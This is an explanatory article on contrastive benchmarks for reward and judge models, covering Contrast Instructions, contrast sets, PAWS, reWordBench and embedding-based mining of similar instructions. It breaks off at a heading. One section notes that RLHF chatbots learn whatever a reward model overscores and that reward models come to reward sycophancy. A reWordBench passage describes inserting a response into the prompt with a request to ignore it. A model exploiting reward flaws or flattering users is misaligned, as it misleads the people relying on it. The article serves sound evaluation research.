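# Contrastive Benchmarks Built from Similar Instructions with Different Correct Answers

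## Reward models, preference data and the idea of a hard negative

A contrastive instruction benchmark tests models that grade other models' answers. Each item pairs two similar instructions that need different answers, and the grading model passes if it matches each answer to its own instruction. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced one such benchmark, Contrast Instructions, in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. They illustrated it with two questions one letter apart: "What does RAM stand for in computing?" ("Random Access Memory") and "What does ROM stand for in computing?" ("Read-Only Memory"). Both answers are short, fluent expansions of a computing acronym, so a grading model that has learned only what good answers generally look like has no basis for choosing between them and may well score "Read-Only Memory" higher for the RAM question.

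The idea comes from older work on contrast sets, which researchers make by editing test inputs slightly, usually in a way that changes the correct answer. Contrast Instructions needs no editing because a program finds the pairs in existing data.

### Two kinds of grading model

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response in the context of an instruction. It is trained on preference data, which consists of records of an instruction, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that these records usually come from people who see an instruction with two candidate responses and say which they prefer, sometimes also by how much. In other projects, people rank four or more responses at once, or a language model chooses. Developers then copy a language model, give it a final layer that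 outputs a single number, and train the copy on the records. The labels are noisy because annotators often disagree, and Lambert and colleagues note that this limits accuracy on some older preference test sets to 60 to 70%.

Training minimises a pairwise ranking loss, which Shen and colleagues write as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,\,r^+,\,r^-)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(I \circ r^+) - R_\theta(I \circ r^-)\big)\Big]$$

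Here $I$ is the instruction, $r^+$ is the preferred response and $r^-$ is the dispreferred one. The sign $\circ$ joins two texts end to end into a single input. $R_\theta$ is the reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all records in the dataset. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the gap between the two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a person prefers $r^+$. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the sigmoid gives 0.88 and the record adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging. If the scores are equal, the record adds 0.69, and if the preferred response scores 2 points lower, it adds 2.13. Training therefore raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's.

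The loss depends only on the gap between two scores for the same instruction. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that the loss is therefore unchanged if every score under an instruction is shifted by an amount that depends only on that instruction. The loss never compares one response under two different instructions. An experiment is needed to find out whether a trained reward model fails such a comparison because, as the paper states explicitly, the algebra does not predict how a model scores a response under the wrong instruction.

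A judge model is a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. It needs no preference training of its own. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a well-known chatbot benchmark. Under this prompt, the judge must pick the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better, disregard the responses' length and order, and end with a verdict for A, B or a tie. The judge therefore sees the user's instruction and is asked to use it, but this does not guarantee that its verdict depends on the instruction.

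Mistakes by either kind of grader affect the models and rankings that depend on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage for which most reward models are built, the chatbot writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. The chatbot therefore learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers and to filter training data, and researchers use judge models in place of human raters to rank chatbots.

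### Why ordinary preference pairs are a weak test

Both responses in a preference record are written for the same instruction, and both are usually on topic. Often one is simply better written (fuller, tidier, more polite), so a grader can pick the winner from the responses alone, with little or no use of the instruction. The grader is then relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being the property the task is about. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, verbosity and markers of confidence as typical shortcuts in reward models. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) adds tone and sycophancy, and explains that sycophancy becomes a shortcut when most of the preferred responses in the training data agree with the user, because agreement itself then starts to earn reward.

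Length is the longest-documented bias in reward models. Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward scores correlated strongly with response length. When they trained chatbots with length as the only reward, they reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had brought over ordinary fine-tuning. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that trained reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a growing share of the records. With clean labels, the correlation between length and score was 0.16. Swapping half of the labels left them with no information, yet the model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.39.

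A more direct check is whether the preferred response fits its instruction better than the dispreferred one. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a decoder that links responses back to prompts, tested on 300 preference pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety. The decoder could tell a preferred response from a stylistic rewrite of it in up to 87.7% of cases. Its accuracy at telling preferred from dispreferred responses stayed near 50%, regardless of how much training data it had. This fits the view that both responses in an ordinary pair suit the instruction about equally well, although a better decoder might find a difference.

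Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, went further and deleted the question. Their reward models grade mathematical reasoning and were trained on correctness labels rather than preferences, so they are only loosely comparable to chatbot graders. On average over four mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% without any selection among its answers. Accuracy rose to 66.5% when a reward model picked the best of 16 attempts, and to 66.1% when it picked without the questions, so most of the small gain remained. However, a worked solution tends to repeat the quantities in the problem, so much of the question was probably still available to the reward model. Replacing the question with one from another problem changed the reward models' scores more than deleting it did, and changing the numbers in the original question changed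 them most.

Reward models do take instructions into account. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses from two public datasets and scored each one under its own instruction and under four others drawn at random. The response got its highest score under its own instruction in about 86 to 99% of cases, depending on the reward model, compared with 20% for guessing.

A random instruction is nearly always about a different topic, so a reward model can get the item right by matching the topic alone. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also had a language model write related instructions that asked for something different, and responses lost less of their score when paired with these. The average drop was smaller for all seven reward models compared, though only barely for one of them. For ArmoRM, it shrank from 3.65 standard deviations under random instructions to 1.90 under related ones. *RMGAP*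 (2026) describes a test in which matching the topic doesn't help. It starts from four responses in different styles and adds a prompt tailored to each. For instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one goes with a prompt about a community workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent open reward model, chose correctly in 70.0% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The same model had matched responses to their own instructions 99% of the time against random alternatives. The two percentages come from tasks that measure different things, but the contrast suggests that the choice of wrong alternative matters a great deal.

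### Hard negatives and false negatives

In machine learning, a wrong answer in a test item is called a negative. A recipe for tomato soup is a negative for the question about RAM, but a useless one because any grader will reject it. A hard negative is a wrong answer that is easily mistaken for a right one. In these benchmarks, it is usually the correct answer to a similar instruction. "Read-Only Memory" is a hard negative for the RAM question because it correctly answers the ROM question, and a person who preferred it there was right to do so. To reject it, a grader has to use the one letter that differs between the instructions. RewardBench, a test suite for reward models by Lambert and colleagues, includes rejected responses of this kind, which look high in quality but answer the wrong prompt.

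Shen and colleagues ran two kinds of test on the same reward models, which they had trained from LLaMA-7B. On ordinary held-out preference pairs, the models chose the preferred response 75.6% of the time. When they had to choose between the correct answer to an instruction and the answer to a similar instruction, they were right 53.6% of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that pairs with one clearly good and one clearly bad response make reward models appear better than they are.

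A search for hard negatives can turn up false negatives, which are answers labelled wrong that are in fact acceptable for the instruction. One sample item that Shen and colleagues print from their Twitter data comes close. It has two messages to paraphrase, both reporting that EJ Manuel, an American football player, is the first quarterback picked in the draft. One is slangy ("my bro from the 757"), and the other names the 2013 NFL Draft. The benchmark's answer for the second message is "EJ Manuel selected as the 1st QB in the 2013 NFL Draft", and it counts this answer as wrong for the slangy one. As a paraphrase of the slangy message, the answer adds the year and the league and drops the tone, but plenty of readers would accept it. A grader that scores it highly therefore loses the point for what is arguably a sound judgement.

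### Measuring how alike two instructions are

A dataset may hold many thousands of instructions, and nobody is going to search it by eye for pairs like RAM and ROM. A program can do it with sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a vector that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together. Shen and colleagues used SimCSE, an embedding model whose vectors have 768 dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

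$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

To illustrate cosine similarity with invented two-dimensional embeddings, suppose the RAM question is at (4, 3), the ROM question at (5, 0) and a question about tomato soup at (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 25. For RAM and ROM, the dot product is 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20, which gives a similarity of 0.80. For RAM and soup, it is 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A rewording of the RAM question, "What is RAM short for?", at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, to the original.

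The reworded RAM question is more similar to the original than the ROM question is, but it has the same answer as the original. A program that took the most similar pairs would fill the benchmark with false negatives, so Shen and colleagues keep only pairs whose similarity falls between a lower and an upper limit.

### The construction in four steps

Building a contrastive benchmark from preference data then goes as follows.

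1. Mine. Compute an embedding for every instruction in the dataset and keep the pairs that are similar, but not too similar. These are the mined pairs.
2. Check that the two instructions in each pair really need different answers. In Contrast Instructions the upper limit on similarity does this job by itself, which keeps the whole procedure automatic and lets items like the one about the draft through. Human readers would catch more of them, at a price.
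3. Attach answers. Each instruction came from a preference record, so it already has a response that people preferred. That response becomes the right answer for its own instruction and the hard negative for the other. The dispreferred responses drop out.
4. Score. Give the reward model the RAM question with each of the two answers in turn, and count a success if "Random Access Memory" gets the higher number. Over all items, the share of successes is the response consistency. Then hold the answer fixed and change the question: "Random Access Memory" should score higher under the RAM question than under the ROM question, and the share of cases in which it does is the instruction consistency. A judge model that compares two responses to one instruction can take only the first of these tests.

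## Contrast sets and the detection of shortcut learning

Reward models pick up shortcuts such as length because those shortcuts work in their training data. The shortcuts usually work in the test data too, because researchers tend to split one dataset at random into training and test sets, which then share the same accidental regularities. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that fake-news and sarcasm detectors relied on the length of a text, and it concludes that the standard 80/20 split cannot detect shortcut learning. It recommends a further test on data from a different source and a check with length held constant.

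### Annotation artifacts in natural language inference

Shortcut learning is well documented in natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). For each premise in the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) showed that the workers' writing habits often revealed the label.

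One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradiction says that she is not taking money for her sticks. The neutral hypothesis says that she is selling them to provide for her family, and the entailed one replaces the exact head count with "at least three people". Similar patterns recur across the data. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" point to contradiction, and generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment. Length is also a clue, since in SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the guidelines primed the workers, since the sample entailment in the guidelines turns two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

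To measure how well these clues alone predict the label, they trained a blind baseline, a model that sees only part of the input. This one was a simple text classifier that saw only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%. They called the items that the blind classifier got right Easy and the rest Hard, and ran three ordinary NLI models on both groups. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The Hard score is still more than twice what random guessing among the three labels would give, so DIIN had learned a good deal beyond the clues, though less than its overall score suggests.

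Deleting the Easy items doesn't solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a clue to the opposite answer. The problem is the correlation between clues and labels across the whole dataset, not errors in individual items. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label LLM-written hypotheses without the premises. A classifier trained on one LLM's hypotheses did much better on other LLMs' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that LLMs write in similar ways.

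### The local decision boundary

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed leaving the dataset as it is and adding test items very close to existing ones. Their argument treats every possible input as a point on a plane, coloured by its correct label. The true border between the colours may be very winding, but a dataset with artifacts covers only some patches of the plane, and within those patches a straight line may separate the colours well. Test items from the same source fall in the same patches, so a model that has learned only the straight line passes. Language is too large a space for anyone to fill every gap, so Gardner and colleagues take one test item, the pivot, and fill in its immediate surroundings.

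They define the local decision boundary around a pivot $x$ as

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

where $x'$ is a nearby input, $y'$ is its correct label, $d$ is a measure of distance between inputs, and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the neighbourhood. "Boundary" normally means the surface that separates two labels. Here it means the labelled points themselves, because sentences don't form a continuous space in which one could draw a surface.

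A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually one in which the new labels differ from the pivot's. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every item right. Over $N$ sets, its contrast consistency is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x') = y' \ \text{for all}\ (x', y') \in C(x_i)\big]$$

where $\hat{y}(x')$ is the model's answer and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the published results, the pivot itself counts as a member of its set.

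This measure can differ greatly from ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model calls a film review negative if it contains the word "dull" and positive otherwise. An expert takes one review as the pivot and writes three variants.

| Review | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|
| The film was long and dull. (pivot) | negative | negative |
| The film was long and gripping. | positive | positive |
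| The film was long and funny. | positive | positive |
| The film was long and never dull. | positive | negative |

The model gets three of the four items right. Over ten such sets, it gets 30 of 40 items right, an accuracy of 75%, but its consistency is zero because every set contains an error. Another model could have the same accuracy but make all ten of its errors in three sets, leaving seven sets without errors and a consistency of 70%. Only the first model fails in the same way around every pivot.

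Consistency also depends on set size. A model that guesses randomly between two labels gets both items in a pair right 25% of the time, but all items in a set of six right only 1.6% of the time, so consistency scores from benchmarks with different set sizes are not comparable.

### How experts wrote the sets

The definition leaves open what counts as a small distance and how to sample within it. Gardner and colleagues left both to experts, usually the people who had built the dataset. The experts listed the abilities their dataset was meant to test, drew pivots from its test set and edited them accordingly. For DROP, which asks for numerical reasoning about a paragraph, they changed "shortest" to "longest", added reasoning steps, or altered the order of events. For NLVR2, in which a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs, they might change "twice the number of dogs" to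 "three times", or replace one of the photographs.

Small edits change the correct answer but keep any artifacts in the original, so a model that relies on an artifact gives the same answer as before, which is now wrong. The experts worked without looking at a model's output, because adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong, would have tied the sets to that model's peculiarities. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took about 17 to 50 hours.

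The exception was parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure, where an edit took 10 to 15 minutes. The experts chose sentences in which a phrase could attach to either a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks". Changing the sentence to "They demanded talks with great urgency" makes the phrase attach to "demanded".

Gardner and colleagues then tested a model at or near the best then available for each of ten datasets.

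| Dataset | Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which of two events came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | What does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
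| DROP | Numerical reasoning about a paragraph | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out who or what a text refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a background text to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

All scores are out of 100. Some tasks use plain accuracy, while DROP and Quoref give partial credit for answers that partly match the correct one. Every model scored between 4.6 points (PERSPECTRUM) and 25.7 points (DROP) lower on the contrast sets.

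The parsing row is especially informative because each of its 150 sets has just two items. The percentages correspond to 97 originals right, 69 edited sentences right and 26 pairs with both right. The parser therefore got exactly one sentence right in 114 pairs, as happens when it picks the same attachment both times. Gardner and colleagues also conclude that, given "demanded talks with", the parser favours one attachment and rarely changes it in response to the rest of the phrase. The same parser design scores 95.7% on a standard parsing test, where few sentences depend on this choice.

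High scores on contrast sets prove less than low ones. Gardner and colleagues write that the sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that the model answers incorrectly near a pivot (the original test example), but a pass shows only that it answers correctly on the few variants someone wrote.

### PAWS: generated sentences with human labels

Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could make such edits, because changing an input so that its label changes usually requires a model that can already do the task. A year earlier, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) had avoided this difficulty by using a program to write the sentences and people to label them.

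Models usually learned to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases by training on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which contains 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. About 1,000 of these pairs consist of exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so the rule "same words, same meaning" usually works within QQP. The rule fails on "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues made pairs like this one in four steps.

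1. A program tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organisations. The sequence of tags becomes a template.
2. It refills the template with the sentence's own words, putting each word only where its tag fits, so "New York" and "Florida" can change places. A language model scores the candidates, and the program keeps the best rearrangement if it reads nearly as naturally as the original. About 3% of the candidates get through.
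3. Swapping words mostly produces sentences with a different meaning. To get paraphrases as well, the program translates Wikipedia sentences into German and back, keeping results that reuse most of the words, many of them in a new order.
4. People correct or reject clumsy sentences from the swapping step. Five raters then judge each pair, and it stays in the experiments only if at least four agree.

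All six models were trained on QQP, first without and then with about 12,000 PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. BERT was the strongest language model in the comparison. When trained without the PAWS pairs, it scored 90.5% on QQP's own test and 33.5% on the PAWS test made from Quora questions. About 31% of the pairs in that PAWS test are paraphrases, so BERT did little better than a model that answers "paraphrase" every time. After training with the PAWS pairs, it scored 85.0% on PAWS and still scored 90.5% on QQP.

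That gain of more than 50 points looks smaller against the fairer baseline of always answering "not a paraphrase", which would score about 69%. Two of the other models scored just below that, at 66.5% and 67.4%. A model that represents a sentence only by its words and adjacent word pairs went from 29.0% to 30.0%. The remedy worked for BERT because BERT could represent word order across a whole sentence, but training on QQP had rarely required it to.

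### Changes of meaning and changes of wording

A contrast set tests whether a model's answer changes when the meaning changes. The complementary test changes only the wording and checks that the answer stays the same. A poor model can pass either test alone. A model that always gives the same answer passes the rewording test. On a task with two labels, a model that reverses its answer after every edit gets every label-changing edit right wherever it got the original example right.

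The word "consistency" can mislead because papers use it for both tests. In *SCORE* (2025), the consistency rate is the share of prediction pairs for a question that agree with each other, whether or not they are correct, whereas contrast consistency requires correct answers. Models that agree with themselves more often are not always more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested many language models on paraphrased benchmark questions and found that, among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79).

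*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models by changing only the wording. Wu and colleagues describe it as a complement to work such as Shen and colleagues', which alters the meaning. They took the items in RewardBench, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and applied 28 transformations that should not change which response is better. Some transformations use fixed templates, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases written by a language model, and the rest are specific to code, mathematics or safety. They tested seven reward models and three judge models, all near the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024.

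Adding spaces around punctuation lowered accuracy by at most 2 points, but paraphrasing lowered Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 91% to 75% and internlm2-20b-reward from 88% to 80%. Another transformation copied the better response into the prompt with a request to ignore it, which lowered URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B from 87% to 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the seven reward models, the one that scored highest on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

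One result closely resembles the NLI case. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the better response always puts its final answer in a typeset box, and the worse one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. The Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%, so part of its score had come from the format. It still chose correctly far more often than chance, and internlm2-20b-reward's accuracy didn't fall at all.

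Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, by penalizing the squared difference between the two. On Chat Hard, RewardBench's set of subtle conversational items, the transformations lowered a standard model's accuracy by 16.6 points and the new model's by 8.7. The drop was smaller partly because the new model started lower, with 66.4% accuracy on the untouched items against the standard model's 70.6%. Its accuracy on the transformed items was higher, at 57.7% against 54.1%. The drop under paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 points for the standard model, 6.4 for the new one), and nearly all the improvement came from the other transformations.

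### Other reasons for a low score

A shortcut would produce a low score on altered inputs, but so would several other causes.

A lower score on altered items does not by itself show that a model had memorised the originals or relied on a clue, because the altered items may be harder. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple alterations of a mathematics problem, which the original solution steps still solve, from hard ones that require more advanced skills. A model that uses no shortcuts could still lose points on the hard ones. *RIDE* (2025) deliberately makes competition problems more difficult, and most models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, score lower on the rewritten problems.

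Human scores are one way to check whether the edited items are simply harder. Gardner and colleagues had members of their team answer at least 100 original items and 100 edited ones from each of four datasets, using only items they had not written. People scored lower on the edited items by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref, while the models' scores fell by 9.6, 4.6, 15.2 and 15.1. Difficulty therefore explains almost none of the model's drop on IMDb, but it may explain a good part of the drop on Quoref, where people lost nearly half as many points as the model.

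Another control is to compare accuracy drops at different levels of difficulty. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) asked models whether two programs do the same thing, before and after superficial changes to the code. Accuracy fell as the problems got harder, but the changes caused about the same additional drop on beginner problems as on advanced ones. The changes therefore seem to lower accuracy independently of problem difficulty, although GPT-4o's results fluctuated.

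An altered input may also be unfamiliar to the model. Reward models rarely receive prompts in which every letter is shifted 13 places along the alphabet, one of the reWordBench transformations, so a failure on them is weak evidence of a shortcut. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed training the model on a small number of the altered items and then testing it again on both kinds of item. If the gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds, the model was probably capable of handling the altered items but its original training data lacked variety. If nothing changes, the weakness is more likely in the model. If the original score falls, the altered items probably contain patterns that conflict with the original data.

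Liu and colleagues found all three patterns among challenge sets for NLI. One set appends the irrelevant words "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which misleads a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. After training on 100 examples from this set, an NLI model called ESIM regained more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost there and kept its accuracy on ordinary items. Extra training hardly helped on a set with misspelled words. On a numerical reasoning set, 100 examples closed the gap completely, but accuracy on ordinary items fell substantially. That is too few examples to teach a model arithmetic, and three simple rules turned out to solve more than 80% of the set, which shows that a challenge set built to test for shortcuts can introduce new ones.

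Labels may also be wrong, because a small edit can produce an item on which even people disagree. The risk is higher for automatically built descendants of contrast sets, such as Contrast Instructions, in which nobody checks the pairs. Using language models to check them creates a different problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, only one of which should be acceptable. It compares language models' checks with people's judgements of 348 English pairs and 1,693 Quebec French pairs. Checking by language models made the benchmarks easier for language models, probably because the checkers resemble the models under test and tend to reject the pairs that such models get wrong.

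A blind baseline provides more direct evidence because it shows that a usable clue exists. But a model that succeeds without the question may have inferred the question or may already know the answer. *BenchMarker* (2026) gave language models the options of multiple-choice items without the questions. When given the full items, models were much more accurate on those they could solve without the questions. But when BenchMarker also considered how the models had reached their answers, the items it classed as containing shortcuts had slightly lower accuracy than the others. Counting every success without the question as a shortcut would have suggested that items with shortcuts had higher accuracy.

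### Evidence from current language models

Unlike the older NLI systems, most large language models are not trained on the benchmark's training set. Their training data may still include its test items from the web, so a good score could reflect memory as well as shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to separate the two with eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7.

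Their method is roughly the reverse of a contrast set. They deleted information that a reader needs, for instance every noun, and measured how much of the model's performance survived. A model that works from the meaning should lose most of it, and one that works from leftover clues should lose less. They report the share of above-chance performance that remains:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

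Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores before and after the deletion, and $c$ is the score for guessing. The experiment compared MultiNLI, which has known artifacts, with ANLI, which is less likely to contain such clues because its annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. With nouns deleted, the models that answer directly kept 36 to 70% of their performance on MultiNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, with the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 keeping 68% and 70% on MultiNLI.

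The experiment also shows how unfamiliar input can distort a score. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MultiNLI items, up from 52% on normal text. By raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its performance, but this figure rose to 49% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for the general preference for one answer. More than a third of the apparent loss was therefore a shift towards a default answer.

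Memorization doesn't seem to explain the difference between the benchmarks. The OLMo models' training data are public, and an earlier version contained a much larger share of ANLI's premises (over 70% in two of its three rounds) than of MultiNLI's (21%), yet the models were more robust on MultiNLI. Across 80 comparisons, the models were no more robust on items whose premises appeared in the data than on the rest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. When nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MultiNLI's style than on items written without MultiNLI's best-known clues. The advantage reversed when the deletion removed the function words that carry those clues, such as "not". This is stronger evidence for a shortcut than a drop in accuracy alone,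 because the advantage depends on whether the suspected clue is present.

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, differed from the other seven on the established benchmarks. It kept 43% of its performance on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, so there was almost no gap between them. These figures come from 400 items per task and are not corrected for answer preference. On the new items, Grok showed the same pattern as the other models.

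## Finding similar instructions with sentence embeddings

Gardner and colleagues needed experts to write their contrast sets. A mining program instead searches existing instructions for pairs that differ much as an original differs from an expert's edit of it, and uses a similarity rule to pick the pairs that probably need different answers.

Contrast Instructions, which tests reward models, and LLMBar, which tests judge models, both use sentence embeddings to find similar instructions. Each of LLMBar's 419 items has one response that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built 134 of those items, the Neighbor subset, by retrieving a similar instruction for each and using the answer to that instruction as the wrong response.

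### The mining algorithm

The program starts from a list of instructions and their responses. Shen and colleagues split each preference dataset into training, development and test sets and took the benchmark's instructions only from the test set, so their reward models had not been trained on those instructions. The program then takes four steps.

1. Embed every instruction with an embedding model, or encoder. The program divides each vector by its length, after which the cosine similarity of two instructions is simply their dot product.
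2. Search for neighbours. The program compares each instruction with all the others and ranks them by similarity. A dataset of $n$ instructions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 10,000 instructions make just under 50 million, which is still manageable. For much larger collections, a nearest-neighbour index finds the closest vectors without comparing every pair.
3. Drop pairs outside the limits, which are meant to exclude unrelated requests and rewordings.
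4. Keep each instruction's own response.

The program never compares the answers, so its results depend on the limits in step 3, which differ between the two benchmarks.

### A similarity band and a capped nearest neighbour

Shen and colleagues kept only pairs with a SimCSE cosine similarity in [0.75, 0.9]. Their appendix gives [0.8, 0.9] as an example of the range, and they don't explain the difference. They probably used the first range, since it appears in the description of how they built the benchmark, but anyone rebuilding the dataset would have to decide what to do with pairs between 0.75 and 0.8.

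Zeng and colleagues look for one neighbour per instruction. For an instruction $I$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, they retrieve

$$I' = \underset{I'' \in \mathcal{D},\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{sim}(I, I'')$$

The retrieved instruction is the most similar one in the dataset whose similarity to $I$ is below the cap $\epsilon$. They measure similarity with INSTRUCTOR, an encoder that takes a short description of the task along with the text. They don't give a value for $\epsilon$ in the main text or in the appendix on the Neighbor subset. The instructions come from three public collections, Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, and they search within one collection at a time. In their example, the starting instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and the retrieved one is a question about how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general.

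The two rules can give quite different results on the same data. The list below extends the earlier invented example to five candidates for the question "What does RAM stand for in computing?"

| Candidate | Similarity | Same answer as the RAM question? |
|---|---|---|
| What is RAM short for? | 0.96 | yes |
| Tell me the full name of the computer part called RAM. | 0.89 | yes |
| What does ROM stand for in computing? | 0.80 | no |
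| How much RAM does a laptop need? | 0.77 | no |
| How do I make tomato soup? | 0.00 | no |

The similarity band [0.75, 0.9] keeps three candidates. The ROM question gives a hard negative, and the laptop question gives an easier one because its answer is an amount of memory. The request for the full name of RAM gives a false negative. The narrower band from the appendix removes the laptop question but keeps the false negative.

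Under the capped rule with $\epsilon = 0.9$, the program returns only the request for the full name, so its single pair is a false negative. With $\epsilon = 0.85$, it returns the ROM question, which is the ideal result. With $\epsilon = 0.75$, it returns the tomato soup instruction, because the rule has no lower limit and always takes the best remaining candidate.

The capped rule therefore picks the candidate closest to the cap, where a candidate is most likely to be a rewording of the original instruction. This gives the hardest available negatives but also the highest risk of a wrong label. Zeng and colleagues could accept that risk because they checked the items by hand afterwards. Shen and colleagues relied on the band to select pairs, which gave their benchmark a mix of easier and harder pairs.

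The rules also differ in how many pairs they produce. The capped rule gives at most one neighbour per instruction. The band can give any number, so a popular topic may dominate the benchmark. If 20 questions about one topic all have pairwise similarities within the band, they form 190 pairs, while an unusual question contributes none.

The capped rule is also asymmetric. The general question about cubes may be the nearest neighbour of the one about side length 4, while the general question's own nearest neighbour is a question about spheres. If a pair falls inside the band, each instruction qualifies as a match for the other, which suits a benchmark that also holds the response fixed and changes the instruction.

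### What the band found in four datasets

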